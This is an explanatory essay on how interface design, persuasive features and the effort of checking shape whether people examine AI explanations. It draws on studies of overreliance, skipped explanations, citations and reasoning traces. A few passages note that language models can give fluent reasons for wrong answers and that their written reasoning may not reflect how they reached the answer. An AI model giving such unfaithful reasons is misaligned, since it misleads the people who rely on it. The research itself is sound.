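# How interface design affects whether people examine AI explanations

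## Explanations, calibrated trust and persuasive design

Many AI products show an explanation beside each answer, such as a list of factors, a highlighted passage, a confidence score, a link to a source, or the reasoning a language model wrote before answering. Designers add explanations partly to help people tell an AI's good answers from its bad ones. Whether people use them that way depends in part on the rest of the interface, including which button is largest, what the product suggests doing next, and what it rewards.

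An insurance clerk might use an AI to help decide whether to pay claims for damaged cars. The screen shows the AI's answer, "Pay", beside three factors (the policy was in force, the repair estimate is within the usual range, the photographs match the description), a confidence score of 87% and a link to the policy. Underneath is a large Accept button, followed by a row of suggested next steps, such as drafting the letter to the customer or opening the next claim. The clerk can open the policy and compare the photographs with the estimate, or press Accept and be on the next claim within two seconds.

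The company that sells this tool may judge it by "engagement", meaning time spent in the product and return visits. Engagement with an explanation means reading the reason and using it to judge the answer, which those figures don't measure. A clerk who works in the product eight hours a day and taps every suggested next step may never have looked at the factors, while a colleague who opens it twice a week and reads every linked policy adds little to the usage figures.

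### Trust, reliance and complacency

Much of the vocabulary comes from research on autopilots and industrial control systems. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, defined trust as an attitude: a person's expectation that a system will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, which for the clerk means acting on the AI's answer. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it, but people act on that intention only as far as time, effort and workload allow. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a clerk with forty claims due by noon may accept answers from a system they think mediocre. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, therefore treat trust as neither necessary nor sufficient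 for reliance. A survey in which clerks rate their trust cannot replace a count of the answers they accepted.

Overreliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. *A Survey of AI Reliance* (2024) defines them in nearly those terms. Overreliance is measured as the share of wrong answers that a person accepted, and underreliance as the share of right answers that the person rejected. Lee and See used the older terms misuse and disuse, and gave real examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so gave up the benefits. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines overreliance more broadly,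 which makes it harder to count. Its definition includes handing a decision to an AI when that is inappropriate, which could be a fault even when the answer is right.

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how likely the AI is to be right in the case at hand. Lee and See divide this into three parts. Calibration, in their strict sense, is a match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Overtrust exceeds that capability, and distrust falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. If the clerk's AI is excellent on cracked windscreens and poor on flood damage, a clerk who trusts it on every claim according to its average record has about the right level of trust overall, but doesn't know that the flood claims are the ones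 to check.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. A clerk who never checks the system's answers is complacent even if they all turn out to be right. Complacency is also not simply a trait of trusting people. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure people's tendency towards complacency. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high scores caught 53.4% of its failures, while people with low scores caught 18.7%. This result is a reason not to infer carelessness from an attitude questionnaire. Lee and See tentatively suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances.

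### One hundred claims

Suppose the AI advises on 100 claims and is right about 80 of them. Each claim has only two outcomes, pay or refuse, so a clerk who rejects the AI's answer is right exactly when the AI is wrong. Three clerks work through the same claims.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Correct final decisions | Overreliance | Underreliance | Agreement with the AI |
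|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 80 | 20 | 80 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| User B | 72 | 6 | 86 | 30% | 10% | 78% |
| User C | 48 | 4 | 64 | 20% | 40% | 52% |

The arithmetic follows an identity that Schoeffer and colleagues set out. Correct final decisions are the right answers a person accepts plus the wrong answers the person rejects. For user B that is 72 + 14 = 86. The AI's own score is the right answers accepted plus the right answers rejected. Subtract one from the other and the right answers accepted cancel, which leaves a simple test of whether the human adds anything:

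gain from the human = wrong answers rejected − right answers rejected

User B makes 14 − 8 = 6 more correct decisions than the AI alone. User C makes 16 fewer, because 32 of their rejections were bad and only 16 were good.

A low rate of overreliance can result from good judgement or from blanket suspicion. User C had the lowest rate of the three clerks and let through only four wrong answers, but the company would have done better with nobody checking. A clerk who rejected everything would have an overreliance rate of 0% and get 20 claims right.

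High agreement is no better as evidence. User A's agreement rate would be 100% whether the AI was right 80 times or eight. An agreement rate close to the AI's accuracy, such as user B's 78%, is not reliable evidence either. A clerk who accepted 78 answers at random would have the same rate, but would on average accept about 62 right answers and 16 wrong ones and make about 67 correct decisions, 19 fewer than user B.

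Final accuracy can also mislead. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that a change to a system can raise accuracy solely by getting people to accept the AI's advice more often. If a bigger Accept button made user C behave like user A, correct decisions would rise from 64 to 80 and overreliance from 20% to 100%. A manager who tracked only accuracy would call the redesign a success. Decisions would be more accurate, but nobody would be checking the AI's claims any more.

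The closest measure of calibration is the difference between how often a person accepts right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. User B accepted 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. User C accepted 60% and 20%, so they distinguished right from wrong answers to some extent but rejected too many right ones. User A showed no difference, which can be reasonable. A clerk who knows that the AI is right four times in five, but cannot tell which answers are wrong, does best by accepting them all, since any single rejection would probably be a mistake. To do better, the clerk needs information about the individual claim, and an explanation is one possible source.

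The example is simpler than most real work, where someone who rejects a bad summary or a mistaken diagnosis may replace it with another mistake. The table also leaves out what each clerk would have decided alone, so user B's 72 correct acceptances could come from checking the AI's advice or from already holding the same opinion. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 dealt with this problem by having participants decide first, then see the AI's advice, then decide again. Researchers can then look only at cases where the first decision differed from the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance measures how often people who began wrong switched when the AI was right. Relative self-reliance measures how often people who began right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. However, Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions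 include no independent first guess, and that people who have made one may anchor on it.

Researchers do not yet use these labels consistently. Raees and Papangelis describe one scheme, used in two of their 22 studies, in which "beneficial over-reliance" means switching from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. Most researchers would call that appropriate reliance, and it would not count as overreliance under the definitions above.

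### Persuasive design

The Accept button and the row of next steps are examples of persuasive design, the use of features meant to change what people do or think without force or deception. *Persuasive Systems Design* (Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa, 2009) presents the standard inventory, the Persuasive Systems Design model. The model builds partly on earlier work by B. J. Fogg and has 28 principles in four groups of seven.

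Primary task support makes a task easier to carry out. One of its principles is reduction, which means cutting the effort a behaviour takes. A one-click Accept button does this, as does the auto-spin function on an online slot machine, an example from Cemiloglu, Catania and Ali's *Explainable Persuasion in Interactive Design*. Dialogue support covers the feedback a system gives its users, including rewards, praise, reminders and suggestions. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa's examples include a heart-rate monitor that awards a virtual trophy, a calorie counter that sends daily text messages, and an app that suggests fruit to children at snack time. The clerk's row of next steps is also a suggestion. Social support uses other people to influence behaviour, through comparison, competition and public recognition. A leaderboard of the fastest clerks would be an example.

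The remaining group, system credibility support, contains features that make a system more believable. These include displays of expertise, references to authorities and verifiability, which means providing links that let users check a claim against outside sources. The link to the policy on the clerk's screen is therefore both an explanation and a persuasive feature. Under the verifiability principle, people find a system more credible when it makes checking easy, whether or not they actually check.

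Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa drew most of their examples from health apps, where users generally want the behaviour that the app promotes. The model does not specify which behaviour to promote. An insurer could award points for claims closed per hour or for errors caught. A reminder could bring the clerk back to the product or prompt a second look at the repair estimate. The effect of a reward or reminder on scrutiny therefore depends on the behaviour it encourages. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa write that computers have no intentions of their own, so the persuader is whoever builds, distributes or adopts the technology. Here, those are the vendor, the insurer and the clerk, whose aims may differ. The vendor may want renewals, the insurer may want speed, and the clerk may want to avoid being held responsible for a bad payment.

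Under the model's ethical limits, designers should be open about what they are trying to persuade users to do. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa reject operant conditioning, the shaping of behaviour through reward and punishment, because it is often covert and because they think users act more or less rationally on their beliefs and values. The model still includes rewards, though, and it is unclear how far a daily points scheme differs from conditioning in practice. Cemiloglu and colleagues are more worried about rewards, arguing that they can make people give more weight to immediate pleasure and find it harder to reflect on later harm. Their position paper is about excessive use and gambling, so it gives a reason to test the idea on AI explanations but no evidence about them. Critics call a design that steers people against their own interests a dark pattern.

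One of the model's working rules is that persuasive systems should be unobtrusive and avoid disturbing users in the middle of a task. This can conflict with encouraging scrutiny, because a designer who wants the clerk to stop and examine a doubtful claim may have to disturb the clerk on purpose. Researchers call a deliberate delay, question or extra step of that kind "friction".

### Two routes to a judgement

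Psychologists have two related accounts of why the same person sometimes examines a reason and sometimes doesn't. Dual process theory, pioneered by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, separates fast, automatic, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate, effortful thinking (System 2). The Elaboration Likelihood Model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, concerns persuasion. In this model, people either examine the argument (the central route) or rely on cues such as the speaker's attractiveness or the number and length of the arguments (the peripheral route). Petty and Cacioppo define "elaboration" as "the extent to which a person scrutinizes the issue-relevant arguments" (quoted in the theory catalogue TheorizeIt). People take the central route when they are both motivated and able to. Those with a high need for cognition, a lasting tendency to seek and enjoy effortful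 thinking, take it more readily, and the attitudes they form that way last longer, according to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*.

*Progressive Disclosure* (2018) applies this to explanations of intelligent systems. It interprets earlier work as showing that people stay on the peripheral route while a system meets their expectations and examine it closely when it violates them. If so, the three factors on the clerk's screen may persuade partly by their number, and wrong answers that look ordinary will get the least attention. Both accounts are easy to apply too broadly, though. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa, who call the routes direct and indirect, stress that the two can operate at the same time. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) say that judgements often combine intuition and analysis,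 and they treat close checking as a choice that depends on its drawbacks and benefits. Nobody can tell from the outcome which route a person took, because a clerk who accepts an answer in two seconds may be following a cue or may be drawing on experience with four thousand windscreens.

### Measuring engagement with an explanation

Researchers have to infer engagement from behaviour they can record. The easiest measure is whether people open the explanation. If the factors sit behind a "Why this answer?" link, the product's logs record who clicked, for every user and every claim. However, a clerk may click only out of curiosity and may close the panel at once. This measure is also unavailable when the explanation is always on the screen. Reading time, usually the interval between the appearance of the explanation and the decision, works for both layouts. But a long interval can mean care,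 confusion or a phone call, and a practised clerk can check three familiar factors very quickly.

Eye tracking shows whether a person looked at an explanation. It can show that a clerk's gaze went straight from the answer to the Accept button, or moved back and forth between the estimate and the photographs. It cannot show whether the clerk understood what they saw, and it needs equipment and participants who know that someone is recording their eyes. Recall tests go further by asking people afterwards which factors the AI listed. But people can repeat the factors without having compared them with the claim, or use an explanation well and soon forget it. Participants who expect a test may also read the explanation in order to remember it.

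Planted errors come closest to measuring engagement as defined, because the definition includes using the reason to judge the answer. The researcher makes the AI wrong on certain cases and counts how many each participant catches. But a clerk may read everything and still miss an error because they lack the knowledge, or catch one by looking at the photographs and ignoring the explanation. One remedy is to separate mistakes in the answer from mistakes in the explanation. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and colleagues that allows for a right answer with a faulty explanation and a wrong answer with a sound one. A participant who reports that the answer is right but the stated reason is wrong has almost certainly read the reason. The number of planted errors also matters, because people who see one on every other screen will soon be more watchful than they would be at work.

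Franklin (2022), in *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes explanations that nudge, by steering the user's immediate decision, from explanations that boost, by leaving the user more capable. He proposes testing for lasting effects by giving doctors an AI tool for spotting pneumonia on X-rays, with different kinds of explanation for different groups, and then testing them again two weeks later without the AI. If they do as well as before, they have probably learned something. The test would not identify doctors who checked every explanation carefully but learned nothing general from it.

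Ratings are the weakest guide because, as Raees and Papangelis conclude, people's own reports of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether they rely on an AI appropriately. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* recorded how often participants used the AI's predictions separately from how willing they felt to rely on it. Behavioural measures are also limited by who takes part. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, and seven of the studies simulated the AI. Such participants often have little expertise in the task and little to lose. A claims clerk who is accountable for bad payments might examine the AI's reasons more closely, though that attention might fade after a few hundred claims.

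## Why users skip explanations, and why unread ones still raise trust

In a 2021 study, researchers watched 16 medical practitioners from oncology departments at three UK organisations use a mock-up of an AI tool for screening prescriptions. Each practitioner thought aloud while working through ten cases. The tool recommended confirming or rejecting each prescription, sometimes wrongly, and offered an explanation. The practitioner then accepted or overruled the recommendation.

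The explanations came in five types. A local explanation showed how much each fact about the patient counted towards the recommendation, while a global one gave the tool's general rules. A counterfactual explanation described what would have changed the recommendation, such as fewer years of smoking. The fourth type showed similar past patients, and the fifth gave a confidence score. The researchers focused on problems that occurred with all five.

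Many practitioners skipped explanations, for reasons the researchers sorted into five groups. Some were not curious about how the tool had reached its recommendation. Some saw the explanation as an obstacle to deciding about a prescription. Others thought it repeated what they already knew, found it too complex, or felt that it lacked context. One practitioner said of the explanation, "I did not feel that could add something new to me". A shorter or clearer explanation might help people who find it too complex, but it would do little for those who expect to learn nothing from it.

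Several practitioners who read the explanations misapplied them. Some misunderstood what an explanation meant, and some looked in it for confirmation of what they already thought. Others doubted it but had no way to test it, such as one who wondered whether an experienced pharmacist had ever looked at it. Interest also faded during the session as the explanations became repetitive. Reading and skipping were also hard to separate. One practitioner remembered the gist of two explanations despite skipping them, while another recalled nothing of the one she had skipped.

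The study gives no count for each reason, and reviewing ten cases on a mock-up differs from a day's work in a clinic. But the researchers had encouraged the practitioners to talk while they read, which should have made skipping less likely. One remedy they proposed was friction, such as a warning to anyone who had spent very little time on the explanation.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) set out to compare ways of presenting explanations in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, and ended up also measuring how often people skipped them. They paid online participants to predict whether Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. In each of 15 cases, participants looked at a student's grades and background, made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 cases. Of the 283 people in the analysis, 72 received no explanation.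 The others received one as highlighting of the important facts in the data table (74 people), a bar chart (63) or written text (74).

In one study, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases. In the second of two rounds, the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation telling participants to choose the plainly wrong answer, and only 13% did so.

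The hidden instruction probably makes the problem look worse than it was. It appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with every participant's first choice, and anyone who read it still had to decide whether to obey a strange order to answer wrongly. The timing data are more informative. Participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed, whichever type of explanation they saw. They seem to have looked for reasons mainly when the AI disagreed. An insurance clerk who behaved the same way would pay less attention to the listed factors whenever the AI agreed, including when both had made the same mistake.

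In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to test a scheduling tool with 12 ward managers and four nurses at a German hospital. The tool suggested six changes to a shift plan, such as giving a particular nurse a day off. One version gave a short reason in grey text under each suggestion, and the other gave none. Three of the 16 participants never noticed the reasons. On average, participants accepted 4.50 suggestions when reasons were shown and 4.44 when they were not.

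The reasons did change where people looked. The suggestions' share of viewing time rose from a median of 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share for the shift plan, where a manager would see whether a change made sense, fell from 71.2% to 63.5%.

### Clicks and questions outside the laboratory

The most detailed field record of source clicks concerns Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above many search results. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults who had agreed to have their page visits recorded by software. The panel made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and about 18% of them produced a summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of their visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was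 a summary and 15% when there was none. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits with a summary and 16% of visits without one.

Searches that produce summaries differ from other searches to begin with. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which uses the same data, 60% of searches that began with a question word produced a summary, compared with 8% of searches of one or two words. Chapekis and colleagues therefore adjusted for the length and form of the search and for differences between people. The gap in clicks remained, but they don't claim that the summaries caused it.

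The 1% figure also has weaknesses. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three sources in each summary, and they collected the results pages in April, by which time Google might have written a different summary. Neither problem seems large enough to hide frequent clicking on sources. Layout may account for part of the low rate, since a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more".

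Newer figures are consistent with this but measure something slightly different. The research company SparkToro found in 2026 that click-through rates fall by nearly 60% when an AI Overview appears, according to the trade site Search Engine Land. That figure covers clicks in general and is only weak evidence about clicks on the cited sources. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a UK survey by Ipsos in which only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. Someone who follows one link a month could truthfully say they click through, so the survey is compatible with a very low rate per answer.

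Besides following a link, a chatbot user can check a claim by asking where it came from or saying that it is wrong. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for such replies in 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. In 368,644 of them, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. The user asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these 368,644 exchanges.

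This is much higher than the rate of source clicks, but the two figures have different denominators, because Biswas and Lin's leaves out everyone who read an answer and left without replying. Their figure also comes from people who chose to share their conversations, who may be unusual. On the other hand, the records don't include source clicks, so a user who read the source and then continued the conversation counts as having accepted the answer. An AI model did the labelling, and a human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of its "check" and "challenge" labels in a sample.

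How often users questioned the AI varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned the AI in more than 70% of their replies. Such conversations were more common when people wanted technical help than help with writing, perhaps because a bad answer is obvious when a repair fails or a program won't run.

Chatbot users may also have had little to inspect. Nearly 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or other outside authorities, but 1.33% contained a written web address. The software that detected appeals to authority made many mistakes, and the saved conversations may have lost some links. Even after allowing for a range of false detections, Biswas and Lin estimated that appeals to authority outnumbered web addresses by at least ten to one.

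### Reassurance without reading

Explanations can affect trust even when people barely look at them. In the Elaboration Likelihood Model, people on the peripheral route respond to cues. An explanation can be a cue that signals competence, much as a diploma on a dentist's wall reassures patients who have never read it. Spillner and colleagues, who recognised this habit in themselves, write that when a language model gives sources or reasoning, one often considers the presence of a source more than its content.

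Something similar came up in the prescription study's design sessions with eight more practitioners. One sketched a mark to show that a medical expert had validated the explanation, because it would be useful "to make people trust the explanation". Participants said they would be more willing to read an explanation that came with evidence of its quality. But a busy pharmacist might equally see the mark and decide there was no need to read further.

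The extreme case is a placebic explanation, which has the form of a reason but no content. "Pay, because this claim meets the criteria for payment" gives the insurance clerk no more information than "Pay" alone. Rollwagen and colleagues cite earlier research on such explanations, in which the presence of a justification raised trust regardless of its content.

Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in their own study. Their tool gave very thin reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", but participants mostly liked them. Of 49 comments about explanations in the interviews and think-aloud recordings, 32 were positive and four negative. Since attention moved from the shift plan to the advice while acceptance stayed the same, the researchers infer that the reasons reassured participants and replaced some of their independent checking.

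The data don't establish that inference. Extra text takes time to look at, so adding it would raise the advice's share of viewing time and lower the shift plan's share even if people checked the plan as carefully as before. The absolute time participants spent on the plan did not change reliably. If the reasons had reassured participants, one might also expect them to accept more advice or feel more confident, but they did neither. A proper test of placebic explanations would compare full reasons, empty ones and none, whereas this study compared only short reasons with none.

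*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers tracked whether participants used the mouse to check the citations in a chatbot's answers. People who checked citations trusted the answers less. When the citations were randomly chosen, people who checked them rated the answers about as trustworthy as people rated answers with no citations. So any trust gained from an irrelevant citation seems to depend on people not checking it. Biswas and Lin's review of earlier work also notes that citations can increase trust when the support for a claim is weak.

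It is less clear that checking lowered anyone's trust, because participants chose whether to check, and the researchers had expected people to check when they already trusted the answer less. If seeing a bad citation lowers trust, designers would improve people's judgement by getting more of them to check. If distrust comes first, citation links mainly serve people who were already wary.

Length and format can also affect acceptance. Spillner and colleagues compared highlighting, a bar chart and a text, each showing which facts about the student had counted most. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who saw the text had about 6.5 times the odds of switching to the AI's answer when it differed from their own, compared with those who saw no explanation. The figure for the bar chart was 4.9, and highlighting made no reliable difference. The text had a much smaller effect on people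 who had used AI before.

The text did little to help inexperienced participants decide when to change their minds. They did so in 76.7% of cases when the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3% of cases when the AI was wrong and they were right. Participants with experience of AI changed their minds less often, in 51.1% and 36.9% of these cases respectively, and were better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

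People who saw the texts took about four times as long over their final choice as people who saw no explanation, so they had not simply ignored the texts, though much of that time may have been spent reading. An explanation can therefore hold people's attention without doing much for their judgement. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for the text of about 2 to 22 times the odds. The text and the bar chart were also both in the study's second round, which used a different AI model from the first, so format may not explain the whole difference.

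### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace, the text a language model produces before its final answer, can run to many paragraphs and often reads like an expert working through a problem. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice flaws in such text. They recruited 800 people through the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed each person a single social situation, with a picture, a description, a chain of reasoning, and an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

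The researchers left some chains intact and altered the others by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. They also varied the tone from hedged ("might", "perhaps") to confident ("definitely", "without doubt"). Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system on scales from 1 to 7.

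| Reasoning shown | Reported an error | Agreement with verdict | Trust in system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About 60% of the people who saw a chain of reasoning with a missing step found nothing wrong with it. Since 15.5% reported an error even in intact reasoning, some of the roughly 40% who did report one here were probably guessing or objecting to something else. Readers can see a contradiction in the text, but to notice a missing step they have to work out what should have been there. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have thought the step too obvious to state. Missing steps were also the most common fault the researchers found in reasoning from six AI models.

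People who missed an error gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for reasoning without errors. People who reported the error gave it 1.99. Flawed reasoning may reduce trust only when someone notices the flaw, but it could also be that people who disliked the verdict looked harder for mistakes. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because the researchers assigned the errors but could not control who noticed them.

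Tone affected scrutiny more than it affected trust. With hedged wording, 50.4% of people reported an error, compared with 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording, while trust ratings hardly changed. These percentages appear to include intact chains, since the average for flawed chains alone was about 58%. Some of the drop could therefore be a fall in false alarms. But Park and colleagues found the largest effect on missing steps, which readers already had the most trouble noticing. The link between tone and scrutiny looks weaker in real conversations. Biswas and Lin found that the ratio of requests for support to acceptances was about 10% higher when an answer expressed uncertainty.

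Participants in this experiment were asked directly whether the reasoning contained an error. Ordinary users reading a trace don't get that prompt, so they would probably catch fewer errors.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who had little except the explanation to help them judge an answer. The participants were high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. The problems covered mathematics, physics and chemistry and came from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a model that shows its reasoning trace. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

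The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. Another saw the answer and the full trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace, which is closer to what the largest AI companies show their users. The remaining two groups saw explanations that a different model wrote after the answer had been generated. One group's explanations gave only reasons the answer was right, and the other's gave reasons for and against it.

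| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

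Overreliance is the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Palod and colleagues use "false trust" for the figure in the last column, which is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

They conclude that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not the answers are right, and that only the arguments for and against improve people's judgement. Their figures support a milder conclusion. The one-sided explanation fits their description best, since it raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong answers by 3.8. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. If judgement is measured by the difference between the two acceptance rates, people did as well with the full trace as with the arguments for and against, and better with any explanation than with none.

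The arguments for and against produced the lowest overreliance, which matters when accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one. But with 25 people and four wrong answers each, a condition yields at most 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is only about seven judgements. Palod and colleagues report no significance tests alongside these figures. The more striking result is that participants in every condition accepted roughly half of the wrong answers, even with money at stake.

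Feeling that you understand an answer may have little to do with where the answer came from. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the full traces. But a different model generated the one-sided explanations afterward, so they could not have recorded how DeepSeek R1 reached its answers. They were probably just easier to follow than a raw trace.

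Participants judged the answer correct 86.7% of the time when they found its trace helpful, and 35.6% of the time when they found it unhelpful. Their judgements were right more often when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7%, compared with 55.8%), perhaps because a confusing trace made them doubt the answer. However, participants rated the traces after judging the answers, so those who had already accepted an answer may have rated its trace more generously.

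Reading a reasoning trace carefully has limits too. Palod and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models' written reasoning did not always match the process behind their answers, so someone can check every line and find nothing wrong without having checked the real basis for the answer.

### When skipping is sensible

Skipping explanations could often be a sensible way to save time. People have little reason to read an explanation if they know the AI is usually right and doubt that the explanation will reveal when it's wrong.

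Spillner and colleagues' data give this view some support. Participants were right 75.1% of the time when they made their final choice in under two seconds, and 66.8% of the time when they took more than 20. Harder cases presumably took longer, so the figures don't show that haste improved judgement, but the quick choices were clearly not random clicks. After seeing the AI's suggestions, participants were right in 72.3% of cases, up from 65.5% on their own. The AI alone was right in about 73%, so they would have done just as well by accepting every suggestion unread.

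It was also reasonable for them to relax when the AI agreed with them. Suppose that a participant's errors and the AI's errors were independent. Using the participants' initial accuracy of 65.5% and the AI's 73.3%, the chance that an answer was right when both had chosen it would be:

(0.655 × 0.733) / (0.655 × 0.733 + 0.345 × 0.267) ≈ 0.84

When they disagreed, the AI would have been right about 59% of the time, so an explanation could help much more in those cases. This calculation assumes that the participants and the AI made errors independently, but they were looking at the same grades and could have been misled by the same student. If so, their agreement would be less reassuring than the formula implies.

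Users may also skip the links because they found the answer on the results page and left satisfied, which search engineers call "good abandonment." Someone who wants to know when a shop closes, for example, has no reason to open three sources. Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, argue that clicks alone cannot show whether a search succeeded, since a click may lead to a useless page. The unopened sources may also be fairly good. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and found that the sites cited in the summaries were more credible than the others on the first page of results. That doesn't show that the summaries report their sources correctly, so a user may still leave satisfied with a wrong answer.

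It can make sense for a clerk to skip an AI's explanation and trust the AI as far as its record warrants, but not to feel more confident because the explanation was there. A clerk who doesn't read the explanation has learned only that it exists. This would be useful information if wrong answers tended to arrive without reasons, as they might from a human colleague who was bluffing and could not think of any. But a language model can supply fluent reasons for right and wrong answers alike, so the presence of reasons is very little evidence that a particular answer is right.

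People who skip explanations also need to be selective about it, and how much checking is worthwhile depends on the effort it takes and the harm a mistake would do. Surprise is a fairly good guide for people who have a sound opinion of their own, because it prompts them to read the explanation when they disagree with the AI. It is much less useful to someone who has no opinion, such as a clerk who has rarely handled a flood claim and isn't surprised by a wrong answer about one.

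## The effort of checking and what paying for it changes

If people skip explanations to save effort, overreliance may be partly a choice, though one they can make without noticing. Vasconcelos and colleagues use this idea to explain overreliance, which other researchers had attributed to cognitive biases or misplaced trust. A person can engage with the task, by doing it alone or verifying the AI's answer, or can rely on the AI. Engaging takes time and thought, while relying takes almost none but means accepting the AI's mistakes. People rarely send their boss an automatically suggested reply to an important email, for example, because a bad reply could be embarrassing.

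People have to choose which claims to check. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an estimate that almost 90% of the utterances in information-seeking conversations contain claims worth checking, far more than anyone could look up. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of the participants said they decided whether to check a language model's answer by considering the consequences if it was wrong. One participant reported being more likely to check an answer that seemed illogical or was hard to judge from memory. These are only self-reports. Lack of expertise was the usual reason for not checking, so the people who most need to check may find it the most work.

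### When accepting pays

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, turn this account into a formula, building on earlier work by Bansal and colleagues. A person sees an AI's answer and either accepts it or solves the problem independently. The formula has five quantities:

- P_AI is the probability that the AI's answer is right.
- P_H is the probability that the person would be right working alone.
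- γ (gamma) is the reward for a right final answer.
- β (beta) is the penalty for a wrong one.
- λ (lambda) is the effort of solving the problem, expressed in the same units as the reward.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the AI's answer | γ | −β |
| Solve it alone | γ − λ | −β − λ |

A person who wants the best average result accepts the AI's answer when accepting is worth at least as much as solving:

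P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β ≥ P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

Collecting the terms on each side gives:

P_AI × (γ + β) − β ≥ P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ

Adding β to both sides and dividing by (γ + β) leaves the rule:

accept if P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

Suppose an insurance clerk working alone would be right about 80% of claims, gains 5 cents for each right decision, loses 5 cents for each wrong one, and finds the effort of working through a claim as unwelcome as losing 1 cent. The clerk is better off accepting the AI's answers if the AI is right more than 70% of the time (0.80 − 1/(5 + 5) = 0.70). An AI that is right 75% of the time passes that threshold, even though the clerk would make more correct decisions alone. Accepting its answers earns an average of 2.5 cents per claim, while working alone earns 3 cents, or 2 cents after subtracting the effort.

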